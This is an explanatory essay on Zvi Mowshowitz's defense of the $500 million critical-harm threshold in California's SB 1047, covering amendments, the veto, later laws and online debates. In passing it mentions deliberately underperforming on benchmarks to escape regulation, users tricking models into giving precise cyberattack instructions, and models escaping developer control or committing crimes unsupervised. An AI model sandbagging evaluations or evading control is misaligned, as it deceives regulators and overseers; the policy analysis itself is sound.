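# Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of the $500 million critical-harm threshold in California's SB 1047

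## The bill and Mowshowitz's writing on it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms". In brief, these were mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that an AI model commits with little human supervision, or other harms of comparable gravity.

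Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the bill's most detailed defenders, writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He concentrates on weekly AI updates and also covers policy, rationality, medicine, education and games. An archived copy of his post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* shows more than 32,000 subscribers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was skeptical at first but reported in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that Mowshowitz had looked more closely and found "a pretty good bill". The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) recommended Mowshowitz's guide as further reading for journalists.

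### What developers had to do

The main duties fell only on developers of covered models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) also became a developer if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. Because a model had to meet both thresholds, the agency could narrow the law by raising the operation count but could not extend it to models below the dollar threshold. When computing costs less than one dollar per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations, so the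 dollar threshold alone determines which models are covered. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz was very confident that this would be the case by 2027.

Mowshowitz summarized the rule for lighter fine-tuning as leaving responsibility with the original developer. The enrolled bill supports this only roughly. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but stayed within the operations limit. Taken literally, this leaves out the cheap fine-tunes he had in mind. The omission is probably a drafting error, and its effect would have been limited because the original developer would still have had to test for what later modifications could do to the model.

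The bill required these developers to take reasonable care to keep a model from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. To "materially enable" a harm is to contribute to it significantly. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the caution a prudent person would use in the circumstances. It weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk it reduces. It does not require proof of safety or make a developer liable merely because harm occurred.

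Mowshowitz relied heavily on the familiarity of this standard. He argued that victims can already sue a company whose carelessness causes great damage, so the bill created less new liability than its opponents feared. It added documentation requirements and gave the Attorney General clear standing to bring a case. He conceded that "reasonable" ends up meaning whatever judges and juries decide after hearing the experts. That is a real drawback for a developer who wants to know in advance what the law requires, but the alternatives he could think of were strict liability or a government checklist, and he doubted that developers would prefer either. The bill did direct courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

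The developer had to have that plan, the safety and security protocol, in place before training began. Developers chose their own tests and safeguards, but the protocol had to describe protections that would satisfy the duty of care, precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance. It also had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications. Finally, it had to give the conditions for a full shutdown, which meant halting training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish it with redactions. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version. Mowshowitz joked that Meta could write a protocol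 consisting of mockery and still meet the bare definition, although it would fail the separate requirements on content.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to put appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to record the tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate them. The Guide slightly overstates the bill by listing publication of the safety test results among the duties. The enrolled text required the developer to record and keep the results and to report the outcome of the assessment to the Attorney General, but to publish only the redacted protocol and a redacted audit report.

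The bill required developers to undergo annual audits by an independent third party, starting in 2026. Mowshowitz called the audits the first requirement that someone could reasonably consider a real added cost. He estimated that cost at under one percent of spending on training compute, citing a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of audits being available for less than $500,000. Developers also had to send the Attorney General an annual compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

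The Attorney General could enforce these duties by civil action. The remedies were damages, court orders to correct or stop a violation, and civil penalties. Penalties applied only where a violation had done actual harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and were capped at 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the duties similarly and adds that SB 1047 focused mainly on how companies develop models, while other state efforts on AI dealt with outputs such as misinformation or discrimination.

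### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate amended it five times between March 20 and May 16, and the Assembly five times between June 5 and August 22, according to the California Legislature's version history of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The June and August amendments changed the bill most.

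| Text | Models covered | Responsibility after fine-tuning | Standard | Exemption for models shown to be safe | Civil penalty without harm or imminent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to May | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Original developer | Reasonable assurance | Yes | Possible |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Passes to the fine-tuner above 25 percent of the original compute | Reasonable assurance | Yes | Possible |
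| August 19 onward | As in June, plus large fine-tunes | Passes to the fine-tuner at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Reasonable care | No | Not for developers' safety duties |

The exemption, called a "limited duty exemption" in the spring and June 5 texts, was absent from the August text. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee proposed dropping it and adding third-party audits. The August changes followed talks with industry, and many matched requests from Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have regulated. Tech Policy Press dates the changes to August 15 and reports that they also removed criminal penalties for perjury and a planned regulatory body, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day.

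Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not mention the $500 million figure or dispute the definition of critical harm, so the veto is not evidence that the harm threshold was too low or too high.

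### Which text each post reads

Mowshowitz first wrote about the bill in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, which covers the version introduced in February and gives critical harm only one line. He called the bill a good-faith effort that would probably help, and worried mostly that it was too weak. He wrote that a developer might deliberately score badly on benchmarks to escape the rules, and that the penalties might not be strong enough.

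Mowshowitz published his fuller defense in spring, after a burst of hostile commentary online. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), dated May 2, goes through the objections one at a time. The magazine Asterisk published a condensed version the same month as *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* Both pieces discuss the spring text of the bill, which used a test of "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to be used to cause the listed harms. In Asterisk, he described that threshold as extremely high. He also wanted the bill to limit the original developer's responsibility for heavily fine-tuned models and to use a fairer baseline for judging how much a model had helped a wrongdoer. The spring text compared a person using the model with a person who had no covered model, and he wanted the comparison to be with someone who had access to covered models already established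 as safe.

The June 5 amendments included versions of both repairs. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, posted on June 6, Mowshowitz welcomed them but regretted the new $100 million condition. He argued that the rule, which had tightened over time, would now loosen because falling prices would let developers buy ever more computing power for the same money. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips.

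Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, dated August 20, analyzes the text that came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The legislature amended the bill again two days later, but the definition of critical harm and the penalty clause he quotes are the same in the enrolled bill. This is the only one of his posts that readers can compare directly with what the legislature passed. In *SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a late-August round-up of public positions on the bill, he stood by the Guide's analysis and offered no new reading.

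His last post in the series, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (October 1), replies to the veto message. He did not believe that Newsom had rejected the bill for covering too few models, since Newsom had earlier warned of its chilling effect and would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. He took Newsom's preference for regulating particular uses more seriously, considering it an honest mistake, at least in principle. He argued that people can put a sufficiently capable model to any use once it is available, so rules about use would burden ordinary businesses without preventing a catastrophe.

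These dates matter when quoting Mowshowitz or his opponents, because some of their claims apply only to earlier versions of the bill. In May he told readers of Asterisk that people who built on someone else's model had to do nothing, and that the exemption would make the burden trivial for many developers near the frontier. Neither claim holds for the August text, which removed the exemption and imposed the full set of duties on anyone who did a large enough fine-tune. The perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division were also removed, so criticisms of them no longer apply. The $500 million figure stayed the same, but the definition of critical harm changed. The spring version covered harms that someone could use a model to cause, while the final version covers harms that a model causes or materially enables, and excludes harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably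 get elsewhere.

### His verdict on the final bill

In the Guide, Mowshowitz called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" and urged its passage. He valued it mainly because it would let the public see leading developers' safety plans and criticize them before anything went wrong. He would have preferred a stronger bill, and he found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a catastrophe or the imminent threat of one. But he thought the August compromises had reduced the bill's downsides more than its benefits. He also expected that if a disaster came first, lawmakers would rush to write a much harsher bill.

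Mowshowitz granted three good reasons for opposing the bill. One is the belief that future AI models will not cause or enable catastrophes. Another is a principled opposition to nearly all regulation, or nearly all regulation of technology, combined with the view that AI is not dangerous enough to justify an exception. The third is the view that companies should deploy AI even when their negligence is likely to enable a catastrophe, because the benefits are greater. He also allowed that someone might estimate higher compliance costs and lower benefits than he did, though he thought most high cost estimates came from misreading the bill.

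This list is narrower than the opposition's. OpenAI, Kohler reports, argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better and dismissed the objection only because he had no hope of Congress passing one soon. His three reasons also don't obviously cover someone who accepts both the risk and the need for regulation but would rather regulate how people use AI models, which is close to Newsom's position.

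## What counts as a critical harm, and why $500 million

The enrolled bill defined critical harm in four paragraphs, (A) to (D). Each of the first three required both a certain scale of loss and a particular way of causing it. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, and the definition had three exclusions.

### What paragraphs (A) to (C) require

Paragraph (A) covers the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. It has no dollar threshold. If a radiological device made a business district unusable and cost billions of dollars but injured few people, (A) would not apply.

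Paragraph (B) covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for it. General advice about hacking would not be enough, even if the attacker then blacked out Los Angeles. The California Legislature defined critical infrastructure as the assets, systems and networks whose loss would seriously damage the state's physical or economic security, public health or safety. A power grid would clearly qualify, but a chain of clothing shops probably would not, however expensive the damage.

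Losses beyond damage to the infrastructure itself can count toward the $500 million. Paragraph (B) covers damage "resulting from" the attack, so food ruined in warehouses across the state by a blackout would count. Lost sales are less certain, because the bill did not define "damage".

Paragraph (C) covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an AI model's own conduct. The model must act with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision, so a theft that a human directs throughout does not count. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. It must also be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human did it, and the crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

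Paragraph (D), the catch-all clause, adds other grave harms of comparable severity, and its reach was in dispute throughout the debate.

Under (B) and (C), then, $500 million in damage is never enough by itself. Mowshowitz made this argument in May, in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, from the general principle that if a law requires both X and Y, X alone does not satisfy it. He wrote that a phishing scam that cost its victims $500 million would not meet (B) because it was not an attack on critical infrastructure. The wording has changed since then, but the argument also holds for the final text.

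### How he paraphrased the definition

Mowshowitz's summaries were looser than his analysis. In February, he described critical harm as "either mass casualties or 500 million in damage, or comparable". The shortest summary in his August Guide is "$500 million in damages from related incidents, or mass casualties." Anyone who read only that sentence would conclude that the phishing scam counts. Yet in May he had listed among the biggest misconceptions about the bill nearly the same reading, that any harms adding up to $500 million would qualify.

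Mowshowitz did warn that his short version was simplified, and he quoted the whole definition further down. Others used the same shorthand. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an official analysis of the bill, refers to "mass casualties or $500 million in damages, as specified", where "as specified" refers to the conditions that his version omits.

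His longer paraphrase in the Guide has the opposite fault of making the bar look higher than it was. It describes critical harm as mass casualties from one of the listed weapons, or related incidents at least as bad as $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure, which the model brings about autonomously or through precise instructions. But paragraph (C) does not mention critical infrastructure, so if a model acting on its own stole $500 million from ordinary bank customers, that would qualify. Paragraph (B) requires an attack on infrastructure, but the damage can occur elsewhere. The paraphrase also leaves out mass casualties from cyberattacks and from a model's own crimes.

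A closer summary is that the first three paragraphs cover mass casualties from one of the listed weapons. They also cover mass casualties or $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime that a model commits with little supervision. That definition is still narrow, and his main point still holds.

### How the wording changed

The dollar figure and paragraph (A) stayed the same from February to the end. Paragraphs (B) and (C) changed several times.

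| Text | Cyberattacks (B) | A model's own conduct (C) |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | At least $500 million of damage, from one incident or several related ones | At least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would violate the Penal Code |
| June 5 | No change | The imagined human offender has the "necessary mental state"; the conduct causes bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property |
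| Committee proposal, June 18 | Mass casualties also count | Mass casualties also count; the crime must be a serious or violent felony |
| August | The model must conduct the attack or give precise instructions; a "series" of attacks replaces "related incidents" | "Limited human oversight" replaces "autonomously"; the crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence |

The phrase "related incidents" in his August summary is therefore left over from an earlier text. No version of (C) required a model's separate acts to be related.

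The spring version of (C) covered a very broad range of crimes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, summarized it as conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human". The June 5 amendment added a condition about the offender's mental state. Mowshowitz called this a technical fix and doubted that the new condition about injury or property would make a practical difference. A commenter on his post argued that almost any act is a crime given a suitable state of mind, so the amendment might have widened (C) to cover a model that merely gave a criminal basic information.

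The August wording reduced that problem by naming the mental states the crime had to require and by dropping the instruction to imagine a human who had them. It left open how a court should decide whether a machine had intent. A judge could have inferred intent from what the model did, or asked only whether a human who did the same thing would normally be guilty.

The June 18 proposal also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" as the bill's central term. The earlier definition covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee thought this was too narrow. It might have excluded a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife.

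Some of these changes widened the definition. Before June 18, a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people but did little property damage could have counted only under the catch-all clause. "Limited human oversight" is also easier to meet than "autonomously", since a model can have a supervisor who rarely checks on it. The requirement of precise instructions narrowed the definition. In the spring text, (B) did not restrict the kind of help the model gave, beyond the general test of how much harder the harm would be to cause without it.

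That requirement drew a new objection from Dean Ball, a policy analyst and one of the bill's earliest critics. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, an August 2024 post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that users could trick nearly all existing models into giving precise instructions for such an attack, depending on how a court read the phrase. Ball has a point about the vagueness, but he treated the instructions as a critical harm in themselves. His summary, like the shortest one in the Guide, leaves out half of the test, because (B) also requires an attack that causes mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

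### Inflation and mass casualties

The bill's spring text did not adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation. Mowshowitz called this a relatively small flaw and asked for the figure to be set in 2024 dollars or otherwise indexed, since he saw no reason for it to fall in real terms. At 3 percent inflation, a fixed $500 million would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years, so the bill would gradually cover smaller harms.

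Mowshowitz got nearly what he asked for. From the June 5 text onward, the bill would have raised the $500 million threshold each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index. The clause seems to count only the most recent year's inflation at each adjustment, so the first adjustment would have left out 2024's inflation, a difference of a few percent. No agency could have changed the threshold in any other way.

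SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that lawmakers could define "mass" more precisely but that this did not seem important. At the time, the phrase appeared only in (A), and a nuclear or biological attack is unlikely to be a borderline case. A month later the committee made mass casualties an alternative to $500 million in (B) and (C), where borderline cases are easier to imagine. If a cyberattack on a hospital network led to a dozen deaths and cost $40 million, (B) would apply only if a dozen deaths counted as "mass casualties". Emergency services use the term for events that overwhelm local resources, which can involve quite small numbers of casualties. Mowshowitz did not return to the question in the Guide.

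### His case for the number

Mowshowitz did not offer a calculation for the $500 million figure, but in the Guide he answered the complaint that the bill's numbers in general were arbitrary. He conceded that they were "guesses and round numbers", but said that the drafters had chosen them carefully with likely futures in mind, and that anyone who writes rules must pick numbers. He compared them to a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, arguing that it would be silly to object that 54 is not safe and 56 is not dangerous, or that road conditions vary.

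The comparison shows that a sharp line can be reasonable even when the risk rises smoothly on both sides of it, but not where the line should be. A highway department can consult accident records, but nobody had comparable records of AI catastrophes. Mowshowitz goes straight from the speed limit to the thresholds that decided which models the bill covered, and gives his reasons for those. He explains that lawmakers replaced a flexible test with a fixed sum of $100 million because critics feared that regulators would use any flexibility to choose the worst possible numbers. The same reasoning would support fixing the harm figure in the statute, but it would support $200 million or $2 billion just as well as $500 million.

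The exact figure probably matters less for the harm threshold than for the cost threshold. The bill covers a developer that spends $101 million on computing power but not one that spends $99 million. The $500 million harm threshold doesn't divide developers so sharply, because they have to judge the risk of future harm and cannot predict losses that precisely. The tests and safeguards that would prevent a $400 million attack on the power grid are much the same as those that would prevent a $600 million one. Lowering the threshold tenfold would matter more, because far more kinds of incident would qualify.

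His other argument is that losses on this scale do happen. Replying to the claim that the bill dealt with imaginary risks, Mowshowitz pointed to the CrowdStrike outage, which he thought had caused more than $500 million in damage in a single incident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, more than ten times the bill's threshold.

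The CrowdStrike outage shows that $500 million in damage is realistic, but it is weaker evidence about AI because it involved neither an AI model nor an attacker. It would not have been a critical harm under (B), which covers cyberattacks, because CrowdStrike's update was a mistake. It would not have been one under (C) either, because no AI model was involved. Even if an AI model had written and released the update with nobody checking, (C) would still have required a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and an honest programming error would probably not be one.

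The example therefore supports his claim that the definition was narrow better than it supports the $500 million threshold. A $5.4 billion accident doesn't qualify under either (B) or (C) because of how it happened. But if one bad update can cost that much, $500 million is not an extraordinary sum for a failure in widely used software, and the bar is high mainly because of the other conditions in those paragraphs.

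### Known facts and forecasts

Ball's main objection would apply at any dollar figure. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that public policy "should react to known facts," not guesses about a technology whose path is radically uncertain, and he included Mowshowitz and himself among those guessing. Ball accepted that AI might become dangerous enough to justify the bill, and that the amended version would then be among the lightest ways to deal with foreseeable harms. He did not think the evidence showed this yet, and promised to change his mind if it did.

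Ball had questioned the figure more directly earlier, in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published the week Wiener introduced the bill. He agreed that the listed harms were bad, but asked whether people wouldn't also worry about a model that autonomously did $50 million of damage. He argued that such acts are already illegal and that governments already spend heavily on preventing them. Mowshowitz could accept most of this, since he too relied on existing negligence law for smaller harms and wanted the additional duties only for the largest.

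The outage shows that a software failure can cost billions of dollars, but Ball doubted whether AI models would cause or enable such losses, so it does little to meet his demand for known facts. Mowshowitz's better reply is that more capable models were predictably on the way, and that without some view into the leading companies, it would always seem too early to regulate until it was too late. Ball wanted evidence before regulation, but much of that evidence would come from the safety tests that the bill required.

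This reply is convincing for the disclosure rules, but less so for the duty of care and the liability attached to it. Ball feared these would burden developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, whether or not the danger turned out to be real. Mowshowitz thought a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous would have little left to do. They disagreed about the burden of acting on a mistaken forecast at least as much as about the forecast itself.

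### Figures in later laws

The California Legislature's next attempt, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, doubled the dollar threshold. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

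The harm must come from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 allowed a series of cyberattacks to count together. There is no catch-all clause, so the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

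SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in that its dollar figure also applies to weapons, so the radiological device that failed (A) could qualify if it destroyed enough property. Its cyberattacks also do not have to target critical infrastructure. But a model that only gives a human hacker precise instructions no longer meets the cyberattack test. SB 53 also clarifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

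New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act kept the term "critical harm". The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Its test for a model's own conduct closely resembled (C), except that the model had to act with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, so the figures in the final law may differ.

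Both legislatures specified a number of human casualties, though Mowshowitz had thought doing so was unimportant. Their higher dollar figures do not show that $500 million was too low for SB 1047, because their laws attach different duties to those figures than SB 1047 did. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. It imposes no general duty to take reasonable care against the harms it defines.

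## Whether ordinary misuse could count as a critical harm

Mowshowitz argued that ordinary misuse is not the kind of harm that SB 1047's definition of critical harm covers, and that a model's part in such misuse is usually too small to count. He was answering critics, who often claimed that a developer would be liable once misuse of its model had added up to $500 million. They reasoned that any product with enough users does small amounts of harm to many of them, so a popular model would eventually reach that sum however careful its developer was.

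### The claim he was answering

Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, made a well-known version of the claim in a June 2024 letter. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a bomb, and that nobody knows how to build one that can't be misused. If the law held motor makers responsible for every harmful use, he wrote, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. He feared that the bill would have the same effect on AI developers, because they could be liable if someone used their model to cause, for example, $500 million of damage.

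The motor law in Ng's analogy covers every harmful use, while SB 1047 covered only a few. A closer comparison would be a law that required makers of the most powerful motors to take reasonable care that their motors did not end up in bombs. Such a law would not apply to blenders, though Ng could still object that motor makers have little control over whether their motors are used in bombs.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted in his May Q&A, illustrated the worry with the FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2023, which put losses from cybercrime at about $12.5 billion. If 5 percent of cybercriminals used whichever open model was most capable, he reasoned, that model would play a part in about $625 million of losses a year. Pope concluded that the bill would in effect ban any open model better than existing ones, even if the new model added nothing to the damage. He also asked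 whether the developer of a harmless email-writing model would be liable if fraudsters attached malware to the emails.

John Pressman, another critic, argued more generally that criminals get a share of the benefits of any general technology, so a fixed limit on total harm ends up limiting how much the technology can be used. Mowshowitz agreed that rules against major harm tend to become rules against major activity. He thought Pressman was reading the bill as far broader than it was, but he took the idea of a cost-benefit test seriously. He suggested letting developers choose between showing that a model lacked hazardous capabilities and showing, before release, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The enrolled bill did not offer that choice.

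### The argument from the structure of the definition

Most ordinary misuse falls outside paragraphs (A) to (C) because it doesn't involve a weapon of mass destruction, an attack on critical infrastructure or a crime that a model commits largely unsupervised. Ng's and Pope's worry therefore depends mainly on paragraph (D), the catch-all clause, which adds other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

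Mowshowitz argued that "comparable severity" requires a harm under (D) to be comparable to the harms listed before it in gravity as well as in cost. If $500 million in damage were enough, the extra conditions in (B) and (C) would exclude nothing, and legislators could have written a single line about cumulative damage instead. He suggested that a very large riot might qualify.

Mowshowitz did not cite any legal doctrine, but courts reason in much the same way. They try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect, and they often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it.

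The argument is stronger for (B) than for (C). Paragraph (D) also requires the harm to be to public safety and security. An attack on critical infrastructure nearly always meets that condition, so if severity were measured only in money, (B) would add almost nothing to (D). But an unsupervised model that stole $500 million from investors might do little harm to public safety, so even under that test, (C) would cover a case that (D) did not.

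In *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*, a 2024 thread on the online forum LessWrong, the user ChristianKl expected "severity" to mean $500 million in damage and considered "public safety" a broad term without a clear definition. The California Legislature defined neither term. It did replace "threats" in the spring version of (D) with "grave harms". This helps Mowshowitz a little, since "grave" describes how serious a harm is as well as how much it costs.

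### Scams and medical errors

Mowshowitz's main examples were a phishing scam that takes $500 million, a million scams that take $500 each, and medical errors whose costs add up to the same total. On his reading, none of them is a critical harm. If people run the scams and use a model to write the messages, he is probably right, because stealing money by email, though a serious crime, does not resemble a nerve gas attack or a blackout.

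The answer changes if a model runs the scams itself. Paragraph (C) covers a model's own crimes, and the losses need not come from one incident. If a model found a million victims and took $500 from each, the harm could qualify under (C) alone. The definition can therefore cover some diffuse harm, meaning many small losses that add up to a large total. This matters more as AI agents become able to carry out long tasks alone.

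Paragraph (C) would not normally apply to medical errors, because an honest mistake is not a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. But if bad medical advice from a popular model led to a thousand deaths in a year, as many as some attacks that (A) would cover, a court could well consider it a grave harm to public safety. Mowshowitz could reply that the deaths were scattered and that the model's good advice had saved more people, but (D) does not require the harm to be concentrated or subtract benefits from it.

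Mowshowitz thought that many smaller incidents, such as medical errors or malware emails, might add up to comparable severity, but only if they caused "at least billions of dollars of counterfactual harm", meaning damage that would not have happened without the model. Pope's example falls far short because the model is involved in $625 million of losses but adds nothing to them. A new model that raised total cybercrime losses by a fifth would add $2.5 billion of harm a year, which might count by Mowshowitz's estimate.

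Mowshowitz's figure of billions has no basis in the bill's wording. It also qualifies his summary, in the same post, that the bill "very clearly" did not apply to diffuse harms of $500 million. The two statements are consistent, but a developer expecting a billion users would want to know where the line was.

### An angry governor and a chatbot

A commenter on the Guide imagined Governor Newsom seeing a political image on X, calling it a threat to democracy and telling the Attorney General to shut down Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In this scenario, the Attorney General objects that the bill deals only with catastrophes, and Newsom asks what could be more catastrophic. Another commenter replied that the Attorney General could try to argue that the image had caused $500 million of damage, but would probably lose.

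The first commenter worried that judges could stretch the phrase "other grave harms to public safety and security" to cover the image. The quotation leaves out the next words, "of comparable severity", which make the case so hard to win. Even a judge who disliked the image would have to find it comparable to mass casualties or a major attack on infrastructure.

Mowshowitz, who apparently wrote the next reply, was confident that the California Supreme Court would apply the law as written, and offered to bet on it. He added that a governor who wanted to silence a chatbot would have a better chance by declaring an emergency. The critic proposed a different bet, that the state's new Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance encouraging developers to censor misinformation or deceptive images. Mowshowitz answered that this was a much weaker claim, since guidance is not a court judgment. Neither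 accepted the other's bet, and the veto would have made both impossible to settle.

The critic's bet concerned the danger that a company might censor its model to avoid a dispute with the state, even if it expected to win in court. That danger is more realistic than a court ruling against a chatbot over one image. But the bill required developers only to consider the state's guidance, and the duty of care concerned critical harms. Ignoring advice about misinformation would have mattered legally only if misinformation could lead to a critical harm, which is again a question about (D).

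### Deepfakes and cloned voices

The deepfake question arose from *My takes on SB-1047*, in which leogao (2024) explained the decision to sign a letter supporting the bill after reading its full text and checking the meaning of "reasonable care" and "materially contribute" with a law professor. ChristianKl asked how the bill, which leogao considered mild, would deal with voice-cloning fraud or fake pornography of real people. Some frauds cost $500 million, and a jury might award that much to thousands of children whose images someone had used to make pornography.

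RobertM, another user, offered to bet at 2:1 odds that the courts would not treat such images as a critical harm under (D). He also said the example failed because image models cost far less to train than the bill's threshold for covered models, and because existing models could already make such pictures, so the exclusion for publicly accessible information would apply.

ChristianKl replied that a large model able to generate video or better audio might be expensive enough to count. A fake of a particular person is also new, whereas bomb-making instructions may already be in a textbook. RobertM answered that almost everything a model produces is new, strictly speaking, so the exclusion would hardly ever apply if novelty were the test. RobertM is probably right about the exclusion's purpose, but the word "information" fits a set of instructions better than a forged video. A court would have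 to decide whether the exclusion applies when an ordinary person could make an equally convincing fake with other software.

RamblinDash, a third user, said that emotional damage could never qualify and doubted that a court would extend (D) to something so different in kind from the listed harms. Shankar Sivarajan replied with a well-known California case in which a court treated bees as fish under the state's endangered species law. RamblinDash pointed out that California's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, so the court had followed a written definition. That reply weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show how a court would read (D), because SB 1047 doesn't define "grave" or "severity".

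ChristianKl's best argument relied on (C) rather than (D). An automated system could make fake pornography of people, email them demands for money and publish the images if they refused. Paragraph (C) would apply if the losses reached $500 million, because blackmail is a crime that requires intent, the system would have little human supervision, and victims who paid would lose property. The paragraph does not clearly limit the $500 million to the injuries and property losses it requires, so emotional harm might also count toward the total once some victims had paid, although RamblinDash was confident that it could not.

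Some people in the thread thought the law should cover such cases. One commenter wrote that a developer whose AI carried out a $500 million fraud should probably have been more careful before releasing it. ChristianKl thought covering such cases would effectively outlaw open models for generating audio and video, which he said might be a reasonable policy but was not a mild one.

### How much the model has to contribute

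Even a harm of the right kind counts only if a covered model, or a derivative of one, "caused or materially enabled" it. In the Guide, Mowshowitz took this to mean a significant contribution, one that is "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". He thought courts would probably have read the earlier wording, "enabled", the same way, and that adding "materially" made this reading certain. The bill does not define the phrase.

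Mowshowitz uses a payroll example to show why causation matters. If a model tells someone how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer should be held responsible. But if it only handles a company's payroll taxes so well that the company can afford to hire another person, who then builds a bomb, nobody should blame the model. The harm is equally grave in both cases and would qualify under (A), so they differ only in causation. By the same reasoning, nobody should blame a model for helping a criminal sort email or schedule meetings.

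The enrolled bill added three exclusions. The first covers harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. Two venture capitalists had spread the claim in the spring that open-source developers would be liable for "contraband knowledge" anyone could find on Google, and this exclusion rules that out. But it applies only to information, so it would not protect the developer of a model that carried out an attack itself.

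Another commenter on the Guide thought this exclusion was too narrow for computer security. An ordinary person cannot write a good computer virus, but many experts can, so the exclusion would not cover a model that matched those experts. The commenter wanted to exempt anything a human expert could already produce, at least for cyberattacks. That would have made the bill much weaker, because a model that gives thousands of people an expert's skills can increase the number of attacks even if it does nothing an expert couldn't.

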